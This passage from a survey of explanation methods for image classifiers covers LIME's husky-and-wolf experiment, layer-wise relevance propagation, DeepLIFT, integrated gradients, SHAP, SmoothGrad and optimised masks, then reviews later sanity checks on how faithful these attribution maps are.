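where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the classifier's probability and g(z) is the simple model's prediction. The factor π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original, so they count for more. The weights in g are the explanation, and the software usually displays the superpixels with the largest positive weights.

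LIME can detect evidence that an occlusion map misses, because it hides several regions at once. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the probability of "dog" is 0.9 if at least one is visible and 0.1 if both are greyed out. If LIME fits all four combinations with equal weight and includes a constant, its linear model is 0.3 + 0.4 for each visible dog, so both dogs appear important. But a weighted sum cannot represent the fact that one dog is enough, so the linear model predicts an impossible probability of 1.1 for the original photograph.

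Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME may be unable to give a faithful explanation if a classifier is strongly nonlinear even in the neighbourhood of a single image. They also noted that hiding superpixels cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

LIME's results also depend on how it divides the image into regions. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tried four methods of dividing biological images and found that the regions marked as relevant varied strongly. Quick-Shift, LIME's default, agreed least with the regions a person had marked. Grey patches also cause errors because they make images unlike any photograph. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes filling the gaps with realistic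 synthetic content instead.

LIME is also slow. Explaining a prediction by Google's Inception network took about ten minutes in 2016. The default settings in the 2019 paper were 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered copies, a tiny sample of the 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) possible combinations. Although its procedure differs, LIME is related to the gradient methods. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that for smooth models, LIME's weights resemble integrated gradients, a 2017 method, summed over each superpixel.

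Ribeiro and his colleagues ran their strongest test of LIME's faithfulness on text, and there was no equivalent test on photographs. They trained classifiers that relied on at most ten words per review, so they knew which words LIME should identify. It recovered more than 90% of them, well ahead of the gradient method that Baehrens and his co-authors published in 2010.

### The husky and the wolf

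In LIME's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple linear classifier on features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal.

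The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, and the two wrong ones were for a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

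| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and the fall in trust was justified. This is good evidence that the explanations made a planted fault easier to notice, but weaker evidence about ordinary use. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The fault was also unusually simple. It was visible and covered a large region, and these students already knew that classifiers can rely on misleading correlations. A fault in the classifier's treatment of fur would have been harder to find, because LIME would have highlighted the animal, as people expect.

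Later accounts often leave out that the training data was arranged to make the classifier fail. For example, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the use of snow as a finding about a trained network and cite it as a limitation of deep learning. The experiment does not show how often networks make this mistake when nobody has arranged the data to cause it.

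In another example from the paper, LIME highlighted the fretboard to show why Inception had misclassified an acoustic guitar as electric. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that this kind of explanation "enhances trust in the classifier". More trust is useful only if the classifier deserves it, and a plausible picture could raise a viewer's trust whether or not it was faithful to the classifier. The husky experiment avoids this problem because the researchers knew the classifier was bad.

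### Coarse regions, pixels and access to the model

The methods differ in what a user needs and in how small a part of the image they can distinguish.

| Method | Access required | Computation for one map | Smallest part shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | Gradients down to the pixels | One forward and one backward pass | One pixel |
| CAM | Late feature maps and class weights, in a network with global average pooling | One forward pass | One cell, often of a 14-by-14 grid |
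| Grad-CAM | Late feature maps and the gradients that reach them | One forward and part of one backward pass | One cell, often of a 14-by-14 grid |
| LIME | The output only | Often 1,000 or more runs | One superpixel |

A coarse map can show whether a classifier used the wolf or the snow, but not whether it used a tiger cat's stripes or its ears, because both may fall within one bright area. Gradient maps are finer, but maps from CAM, Grad-CAM and LIME are easier to read, partly because they leave out detail.

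LIME suits people who can submit photographs to a classifier but not inspect its weights, as may be the case for those outside the organisation that built it. Ayyar and colleagues object that such methods can show that a network relies on the wrong region, but not which layers or filters are responsible, so they are less useful for repairing it. CAM can link a region to particular feature maps through the class weights. Zhou and colleagues used those weights to show that units that respond to dogs' faces and body fur were important to the class "Lakeland terrier".

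LIME also owed less to convnets than the other methods. Most of the experiments in Ribeiro's paper explained text classifiers, including support vector machines and random forests, and the concern about trust would have applied to them even without AlexNet. CAM and Grad-CAM work only because a convnet's late feature maps still have a spatial grid. Even CAM divides the score only among the cells of that grid, not among the pixels of the photograph.

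## Dividing the class score among the pixels, 2015 to 2017

In July 2015 researchers in Berlin published layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes a class score back through a network until every pixel has a share of it. Over the next two years researchers began to use the name attribution for the problem of dividing a score among the pixels. They set formal requirements for the division, partly borrowed from economics, but more than one way of dividing the score could satisfy them.

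### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call a pixel's share of the score its relevance. Positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it. Their main requirement is conservation, which means that the relevances in every layer add up to the same total:

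f(x) = Σ R over the last hidden layer = … = Σ R over the pixels

The basic rule divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each input contributed when the network classified the image. If unit k has relevance R(k), an input i with activation a(i) and weight w(i, k) receives

R(k) × a(i)w(i, k) / Σ a(h)w(h, k)

where the sum runs over all of the unit's inputs. Suppose a unit has two inputs with activations of 1 and 2 and weights of 3 and 1. The products are 3 and 2, which add up to 5. If the unit's relevance is 5, the inputs receive 3 and 2. An input that feeds several units adds up what it receives from each.

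The rule becomes unstable when the products nearly cancel. With products of 3 and −2.9, the sum is only 0.1, so a relevance of 5 splits into 150 and −145. The group therefore proposed adding a small number, ε, to the size of the sum. With ε = 1, the inputs receive about 13.6 and −13.2, which are more reasonable but break the conservation rule because they add up to 0.45 instead of 5.

Conservation is also a weak requirement. The Berlin group defined LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, and warned that some solutions are meaningless. For example, a rule could conserve the total and still give every input the same sign as the score. Every pixel in a photograph of a dog would then count as evidence for "dog".

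The basic rule was less novel than it appeared. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues at Stanford (2016) proved in *Not Just a Black Box* that, in a network with ReLUs, it gives the same result as multiplying each pixel by its gradient, provided that the sum in the rule includes the bias. In the toy unit, the derivatives are the weights, 3 and 1, and multiplying them by the activations, 1 and 2, gives 3 and 2 again. The proof does not cover an LRP variant that treats positive and negative products separately.

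The 2015 paper applies LRP both to convnets and to older classifiers that summarise local image features. Klaus-Robert Müller, a co-author, had also worked with Baehrens on the 2010 paper about gradients, so this line of research began before AlexNet.

### Horses and a copyright tag

Later in 2015, several of the same researchers used LRP to compare a convnet pretrained on ImageNet with a Fisher-vector classifier, the kind that convnets had replaced. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) tested both on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC 2007. (Sebastian Bach later published as Lapuschkin, so many writers cite the study under that name.) The percentages in the table are average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks photographs that contain the object above those that do not.

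| Class | Fisher vectors | Convnet | Main evidence for Fisher vectors | Main evidence for the convnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | Copyright tag | The horse |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | Water below the boat | The boat |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% | Wool texture, with some help from grass | Outline of the sheep |

In a photograph of a horse, almost all of the Fisher-vector classifier's relevance lay on a photographer's copyright tag in the bottom left corner. The average map over a sample of horse photographs highlighted the same corner. When the researchers removed the tag from a photograph, the Fisher-vector map changed completely, while the convnet's map hardly changed.

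The test scores had not revealed the fault, because the two classifiers were only about one percentage point apart on horses. The fault was in the older system, although critics had called AlexNet a black box.

The group also measured how much each classifier relied on context by dividing the average relevance per pixel outside the box around an object by the average inside it. The ratio was generally higher for Fisher vectors, especially for boats and aeroplanes, which usually appear with water or sky.

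They attributed the difference partly to the convnet's depth and higher accuracy, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of either. The convnet was trained on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC 2012, while the Fisher-vector classifier was trained only on the 2007 photographs. The convnet may not have used the tag because the tag was less useful for classifying its training images. The Fisher-vector maps are also coarser than the convnet's because, as *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) explains, the method spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels.

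To check the Fisher-vector maps, the researchers replaced image regions with noise, starting with the most relevant. The score fell faster than when they chose regions at random. The maps that did best in this test used ε = 100 and did not meet the method's main formal requirement, that relevance be conserved. The group used that setting for the rest of the study, and the maps could evidently still expose a fault.

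### Saturation

A derivative describes only a small change, so it can miss evidence that the network already has in abundance. A network with one input and one ReLU is enough to show this:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so a gradient map gives the input no importance, although raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input does not help, since 0 × 2 is 0. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation fail too, because the signal propagated back to the ReLU is −1 and both methods discard negative signals.

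Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), at Google, found the same effect, called saturation, throughout a real network. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, they scaled the brightness of 30 random ImageNet photographs from zero up to normal. GoogLeNet's output for the top class levelled off in every case, and for most photographs it had done so by a fifth of normal brightness. The scores before the softmax levelled off as well, so the softmax was not the only cause.

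They also gave an example of a photograph for which this made the gradient map highlight the wrong pixels. GoogLeNet labelled the photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 99.4%, but most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 99.7%.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar's group introduced in 2016, avoids saturation by comparing the input with a reference. It measures how far each unit's activation differs from its value for the reference, and divides the difference in the output among the inputs. Here are the steps for the one-ReLU network, with a reference of 0:

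| Quantity | At the reference | At the input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| h = 1 − x | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| r = ReLU(h) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| output = 1 − r | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At each step, DeepLIFT divides the change in the step's output by the change in its input. The ratios are −2/2 = −1, then −1/−2 = 0.5, then 1/−1 = −1. Their product is 0.5, which multiplied by the change in x gives 0.5 × 2 = 1. DeepLIFT therefore attributes the whole rise to x. The calculation needs only one backward pass, with these ratios in place of derivatives.

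The Stanford researchers worked on genetics as well as images, and in their first paper they tested DeepLIFT on artificial DNA. They trained a convnet to recognise sequences of 200 letters that contained both GATA and CAGATG. In the published example, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, while multiplying the gradient by the input missed GATA. Since the researchers had planted the patterns, they knew which ones a good explanation should highlight, which is rarely possible with photographs.

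### Integrated gradients and its axioms

The Google group found another way to avoid flat regions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline image x′, usually black, and change it gradually into the photograph x. They average the gradient over all the images along the way and multiply it by the total change in each pixel:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

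The integral is the average of the pixel's derivative as α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the photograph). In the one-ReLU network, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as DeepLIFT's. The group approximated the integral by computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path, which usually brought the total to within 5% of the correct value.

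They justified the method by stating axioms, or properties that any attribution method should have. They had turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated a faulty explanation from a faulty model or from the effects of unnatural test images. The most important axioms are:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The one-ReLU network shows that gradients break this axiom.
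- **Implementation invariance.** If two networks give the same output for every possible input, their attributions must be the same, however the networks are built.
- **Completeness.** The attributions must add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. This implies sensitivity, because a feature that is the only difference must account for the whole change.

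DeepLIFT satisfies completeness but breaks implementation invariance. The group demonstrated this with two networks that always agree:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, networks f and g both output 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT assigns the same values in f, but assigns 2 and −1 in g.

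Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends the axiom by arguing that attributions might otherwise reflect a network's architecture. This makes sense for a loan applicant, who is affected only by the output. But an engineer may want to know how f and g compute the same output differently, which a method that satisfies the axiom cannot show.

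The two groups also disagreed about LRP. Sundararajan's group wrote that LRP, like DeepLIFT, handles saturation by taking large steps instead of derivatives. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) replied in effect that LRP's original rules amount to the gradient times the input, which does not handle saturation. They probably disagreed because LRP covers several rules that treat biases differently.

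Sundararajan's group also proved that the straight line from the baseline to the photograph is the only single route that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Any smooth route between the two gives a complete attribution, but different routes can give different shares. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, cautions that every uniqueness proof of this kind fixes the class of methods in advance, so it does not make integrated gradients free of assumptions.

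The method also helped the group find a fault in a network that predicted how molecules behave. Several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers found that the network's design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so the network could not tell these atoms apart.

The evidence was weaker for photographs. In the 2016 paper, the researchers blacked out the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest, and the score fell more, on average over 150 images, than when they blacked out the pixels with the largest gradients. The published maps also looked much clearer than gradient maps, but some of the clear edges came from the original photographs, which the researchers had brightened or darkened to display the attributions.

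### The choice of baseline

The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that matches the baseline always receives zero. With a black baseline, a black ball on a white background would never appear on the map, even if the network recognised it correctly. The choice of baseline also matters in the one-ReLU network, where the attribution at x = 2 is 1 with a baseline of 0 but 0 with a baseline of 1, because the output has already reached its maximum at x = 1.

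Sundararajan and his co-authors replied that people also need a point of comparison when they assign blame, since they consider what would have happened without the supposed cause. They recommended a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. Black images and random noise both meet these conditions for most object classes. They preferred black partly because it made edges look cleaner, which is a matter of presentation rather than faithfulness.

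Shrikumar and colleagues argued that methods without a reference do not avoid the problem, because they describe the network at only one point. Multiplying the gradient by the input implicitly uses a reference of zero. They advised users to ask what they want to measure differences against, and in some cases to use several references. For DNA, they used shuffled copies of the original sequence as references and averaged the results.

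Later methods routinely average over many baselines. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes expected gradients, which extends integrated gradients from one baseline to a distribution of them. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the attributions then add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output for the baselines. A black pixel can now receive credit because most baselines are not black at that spot, but the user still has to choose the distribution.

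### SHAP and Shapley values

In May 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington published *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the SHAP method. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, all explain an output in the same form, as a constant plus a number for each feature present.

SHAP computes these numbers using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average amount that player adds on joining, taken over every order in which the players could have joined.

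In the photograph of two dogs from the discussion of LIME, the probability of "dog" is 0.9 if at least one dog is visible and 0.1 if neither is. The first dog added raises the probability by 0.8, and the second doesn't change it. Each dog is first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4. LIME also gave each dog 0.4 but overshot the true probability for the full photograph. Adding the Shapley values to the starting 0.1 gives the correct 0.9.

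Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions, which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) explains in plain terms. The explanation must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must receive zero attribution, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

Sundararajan's group also had a uniqueness theorem, but integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. If an output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and both baselines are zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because only that input limits the output along the straight path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output stays at zero until both are present. The theorems are compatible because Sundararajan's covers methods that follow one path, whereas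 Shapley values average over many. Sundararajan's group admitted that preferring one of these answers "seems somewhat subjective".

The number of possible orders is a serious obstacle for photographs. Even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and following one order means running the network 10,000 times. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists several approximations from the original paper. One fits a weighted linear model to a sample of combinations, much as LIME does, and another builds on DeepLIFT. Combining parts of a photograph with parts of a baseline also creates images unlike anything in the training data, which Sundararajan's group suspected could distort the results.

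Lundberg and Lee reported that SHAP agreed better with human intuition in user studies. This agreement is useful if people need to understand the numbers, but it is not evidence of faithfulness, because a model may work in ways people do not expect.

### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs often look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over areas that seem irrelevant. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, June 2017), from another Google group, suggested that this happens because derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to people. The group checked this by gradually making a very slight change to one photograph. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably.

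Their remedy is to add random noise to the photograph many times, compute a gradient map for each copy and average the maps:

smoothed map = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

Here M is the gradient map and n is the number of copies. The group got the clearest results with noise of 10% to 20% of the brightness range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. Baehrens and his co-authors had suggested similar averaging in 2010.

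Smilkov and his co-authors inspected 200 random photographs and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from plain or integrated gradients. They judged the maps by eye because they had no record of which pixels the network had used. They acknowledged that the speckles might accurately describe what the network does, in which case smoothing would remove part of the explanation.

SmoothGrad does not fix saturation by itself. In the one-ReLU network at x = 2, the average gradient stays at almost exactly zero unless the noise is large enough to push x below 1. But the group found that combining SmoothGrad with integrated gradients made the maps more coherent.

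*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that adding noise can push pixels outside the valid brightness range. For a pure white pixel, about half of the noisy copies are brighter than white, so their gradients are computed on images that cannot exist. The paper estimates that this accounts for up to 12.6% of a SmoothGrad map and proposes adjusting the noise to each pixel.

### Masks learned by optimisation

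Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, returned to the idea of covering parts of a photograph. Instead of sliding a square of fixed size over it, they searched for the smallest region whose removal would make the network lose the class. Their mask m has a value for each pixel, from 1 (keep) to 0 (delete), and the search minimises

λ × Σ(1 − m) + probability of the class after deletion

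The first term penalises large deletions, and λ sets how heavily. The program starts with a round mask and uses gradients to improve it over 300 steps. It deletes a region of the photograph by blurring it, because a blurred area looks more natural than a grey patch.

The opposite search looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the class. In a photograph of two dogs, the first search has to remove both and the second can keep just one, which shows that either dog is enough.

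Without further limits, the search found adversarial patterns instead of evidence. In one case, a mask of fine swirls along the rim of a cup stopped the network from recognising the picture. Fong and Vedaldi therefore computed the mask on a coarse 28 by 28 grid, penalised abrupt changes in it, and shifted it slightly at random during the search. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) calls these measures key to the method's visually compelling results. However, the measures also rule out small or intricate masks, even where the true evidence is small, and Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the method did badly on very small objects.

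In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon, not the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, and the researchers noticed that the training photographs seemed to contain more spoons than jars. In 3,558 photographs of animals from 76 classes, the masks marked eyes as more important than feet, on average, in every class.

On about 20,000 photographs from another dataset, the masks' strongest point fell on the right object 37.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for ordinary occlusion maps and 36.4% for gradients. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected to win this test, because the smallest region that decides the class may lie outside the object, as the spoon did. The masks did better in a test closer to their purpose, which measured the smallest box that suppressed the class when blurred. Boxes drawn from the masks were smaller on average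 than those from any rival method.

### How the word "attribution" spread

The titles of the 2013 papers by Zeiler, Simonyan and their co-authors contain "visualizing", "visualising" and "saliency maps". The later methods went by a variety of other names:

| Date | Work | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Bach and colleagues (LRP) | Relevance, pixel-wise decomposition |
| May 2016 | Shrikumar and colleagues (DeepLIFT) | Importance scores, contributions |
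| November 2016 | Sundararajan and colleagues | Feature importance, attributions |
| March 2017 | Sundararajan and colleagues | Attribution |
| April 2017 | Fong and Vedaldi (masks) | Saliency |
| May 2017 | *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (SHAP) | Additive feature attribution |
| June 2017 | Smilkov and colleagues (SmoothGrad) | Sensitivity maps |

In November 2016 Sundararajan's group used "attribution" for the property that the importance scores add up to the network's output. Four months later they put the word in a title and formally defined an attribution as a list of numbers, one for each input feature's contribution to the output relative to a baseline. They also described earlier papers by Baehrens, Simonyan and Springenberg as studies of "the attribution problem", although those papers had not used a baseline.

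The idea came from economists' work on how to divide the cost of a shared project among participants with different demands. Integrated gradients corresponds to a cost-sharing method that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Sundararajan had helped apply the same mathematics to small polynomials in 2011, a year before AlexNet.

"Attribution" did not replace the older words everywhere, and it soon lost its strict meaning. By 2022, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* counted the weights of LIME's linear model as attributions, even though they don't have to add up to the classifier's output.

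## Tests of the early methods, 2017 to 2026

By mid-2017 researchers could choose among about a dozen attribution methods, which often produced quite different maps of the same photograph. Over the next year or so, three overlapping teams at Google and a group in Texas tested several of these methods. They found that guided backpropagation, which makes the sharpest maps, depends very little on what a network has learned. In another test, removing the pixels that the gradient or integrated gradients ranked highest harmed the network's performance less than removing pixels at random. Critics then found faults in the tests, and researchers still have no agreed measure of faithfulness.

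### Judging by eye and by location

Nobody could check the first attribution maps against a correct answer. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew which pixels a network used would not need an attribution method. Most researchers judged the maps by eye, which was easy, or compared them with the boxes around objects that ILSVRC supplied. Some used other tests. The Berlin group, for example, checked that the network's score fell when they replaced the most relevant regions with noise.

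Judging saliency maps by eye favours those that highlight what the viewer expects. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network and no training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. An outline of a bird marks the bird, so a viewer who knows that the label was "junco" may well accept the outline as the reason for the label.

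Localisation tests replace the viewer's opinion with a measurement, but they measure how well a map locates the object, not how faithfully it shows what the network used. A faithful map of the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag would score badly because it would highlight the tag instead of the horse. Mahendran and Vedaldi's fixed blob, which contains no information about the network, scored nearly as well as gradient maps on one measure.

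In the new tests, researchers made a change with a known effect on the network and checked whether the map changed to match. They could do this without knowing what the correct map was.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, chose a change that has no effect on the network's output. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0, and adjusted the biases in the first layer to compensate:

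new bias = old bias − w · m, where w is the unit's list of weights and m is the shift

All the weights stayed the same, and so did the output for every digit. Here is the calculation for a unit with a single input and a weight of 2:

| | Original | Shifted by −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bias | 1 | 3 |
| Weight × pixel + bias | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | −1 |

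The two networks treat every digit identically, so Kindermans and colleagues argued that the attribution maps for both should be identical. The gradient and guided backpropagation produced identical maps, but multiplying the gradient by the input did not, and neither did LRP's basic rule. Integrated gradients produced different maps with a baseline of zeros, but identical maps when the baseline was a black image, with every pixel set to the lowest value in the data.

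The researchers then added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, which changed the maps from integrated gradients with either baseline. They also used a hand-drawn cat to calculate a shift that would make the cat appear when the gradient of one digit was multiplied by the input. They limited this shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients, although the network's output had not changed.

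The test is less damaging than the cat example suggests. In the shifted data, zero stands for white, so a baseline of zeros no longer represents the same picture. The formula for integrated gradients uses only the difference between image and baseline, so adding the shift to the baseline too would restore the original map. The experiment does show that whoever prepares the data can influence the map, which matters to anyone who receives an explanation from somebody else. Kindermans and colleagues noted that normalising the data to cancel their shifts would have helped many of the methods, but would not protect against every transformation.

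Passing the test is weak evidence for a method. Guided backpropagation passed because it uses only the weights and the pattern of active units, and the shift changes neither. The network was also simple, and the paper describes it inconsistently, as a convnet in one sentence and as three fully connected layers of 1,024 units in the next.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

A map that explains what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, working down from the output, and compared the map after each step with the original. They also shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them. Such a network can memorise the labels of its training images with over 95% accuracy, but does no better than chance on new images.

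"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) tested attribution methods on networks with random weights and on networks trained with random labels. For the random-weights test, the researchers took Inception v3, a convnet trained on ImageNet, and randomised its weights in 17 steps. They ran both tests on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
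|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and became more broken up |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still marked most of the digit |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs changed at once, but the object's outline remained | Signs changed, but the digit's shape remained |

Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its detail from guided backpropagation, also stayed almost the same when the weights were random. A developer could not use a picture that looks the same for an untrained network to find a fault in a trained one. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a medical scan, where a map cannot explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis if it stays the same after the diagnoses are assigned at random.

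Integrated gradients gave a mixed result because the method always assigns zero attribution to pixels that match the baseline. Most of an image of a handwritten digit is black, so with a black baseline the digit's shape survives even if the gradient is pure noise. When the researchers compared signed maps of the ImageNet photographs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When they ignored the signs, the maps still resembled the originals. Most published maps drop the signs or show them only as shades, so a viewer could easily mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a sound explanation.

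To explain why some maps look like edge drawings, the researchers worked out the gradient for a network with one filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a smooth area the same ReLUs are active everywhere, so the map is flat. At an edge the set of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient. The researchers suggested that something similar might happen in deeper networks but did not prove it.

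### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

A few months earlier, Nie, Zhang and Patel had argued in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet largely rebuild the input image, and that this has little to do with the network's decision.

Their argument starts with a network whose weights are all random. A toy case with a patch of two pixels, (1, 0), shows the mechanism. The network has four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two respond positively to the patch. Each filter comes in two copies, one that raises the class score by 1 when active and one that lowers it by 1.

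- The gradient adds up the active filters with their signs. The copies cancel, and the result is (0, 0).
- Guided backpropagation keeps only the active filters that raise the score. The result is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch itself at twice the strength.
- The deconvnet keeps every filter that raises the score, active or not. The four cancel, and the result is (0, 0).

Each active filter points partly in the direction of the patch, so adding up many of them reproduces it, even when they are untrained. In a large random network the cancellation is imperfect, which leaves noise instead of zeros. Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation can approximate the input image to any accuracy, given enough filters. Roughly a thousand three-by-three colour filters are enough for a small error. Max pooling usually selects positions where a filter is active, so a deconvnet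 with pooling behaves much like guided backpropagation. This agrees with the Freiburg group's finding that the deconvnet failed without switches.

The small size of the filters is essential. In an experiment with random weights, a network with 64 convolutional filters gave a better picture of a cat than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units.

The proof does not cover trained networks, so Nie and colleagues relied on approximations and experiments for those. They argued that a trained network recovers only part of the image because its filters do not respond to some patches, such as those without edges. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they used each method to make maps for two randomly chosen classes. On average, the two gradient maps differed much more than the two deconvnet maps or the two guided backpropagation maps. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda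 very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two hardly changed.

The comparison of classes is convincing for guided backpropagation but overstates how well the gradient does. Two maps full of unrelated noise are also far apart, so a large distance does not show that gradient maps change in the right places. The guided backpropagation result helps explain why Mechanical Turk workers in the Grad-CAM study could not tell which class a picture made with that method was for.

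### Objections to the randomisation test

The same weakness affects how Adebayo and colleagues compared maps. One of their measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images patch by patch and is close to zero when the patches do not vary together. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that random noise comes close to the best possible score. A program that ignored the network and produced fresh noise each time would therefore appear highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps.

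Binder and colleagues also objected to randomising the layers from the top down. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot use it, whether their weights are trained or random. A faithful map should leave the lake dark in both cases, so the two maps should be somewhat similar. ResNets, a newer kind of convnet, also have connections that skip layers. When the researchers randomised one layer of a ResNet, the class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a faithful map should stay similar too.

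They then ran a different test on 1,000 photographs, replacing the 30 regions that each method ranked highest with blurred copies and measuring how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, nearly the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. Several of the co-authors had helped to develop LRP, so they had an interest in this result, but the proof about noise does not depend on it.

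An earlier result supports their view that a method can produce similar maps without being insensitive. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) randomised a network's last layer and calculated the rank correlation between the explanations before and after. It was 0.49 for occlusion of one feature at a time, 0.30 for the gradient and integrated gradients, and 0.11 for SHAP. Yet occlusion must depend on the network, because every value on its map is a change in the network's output.

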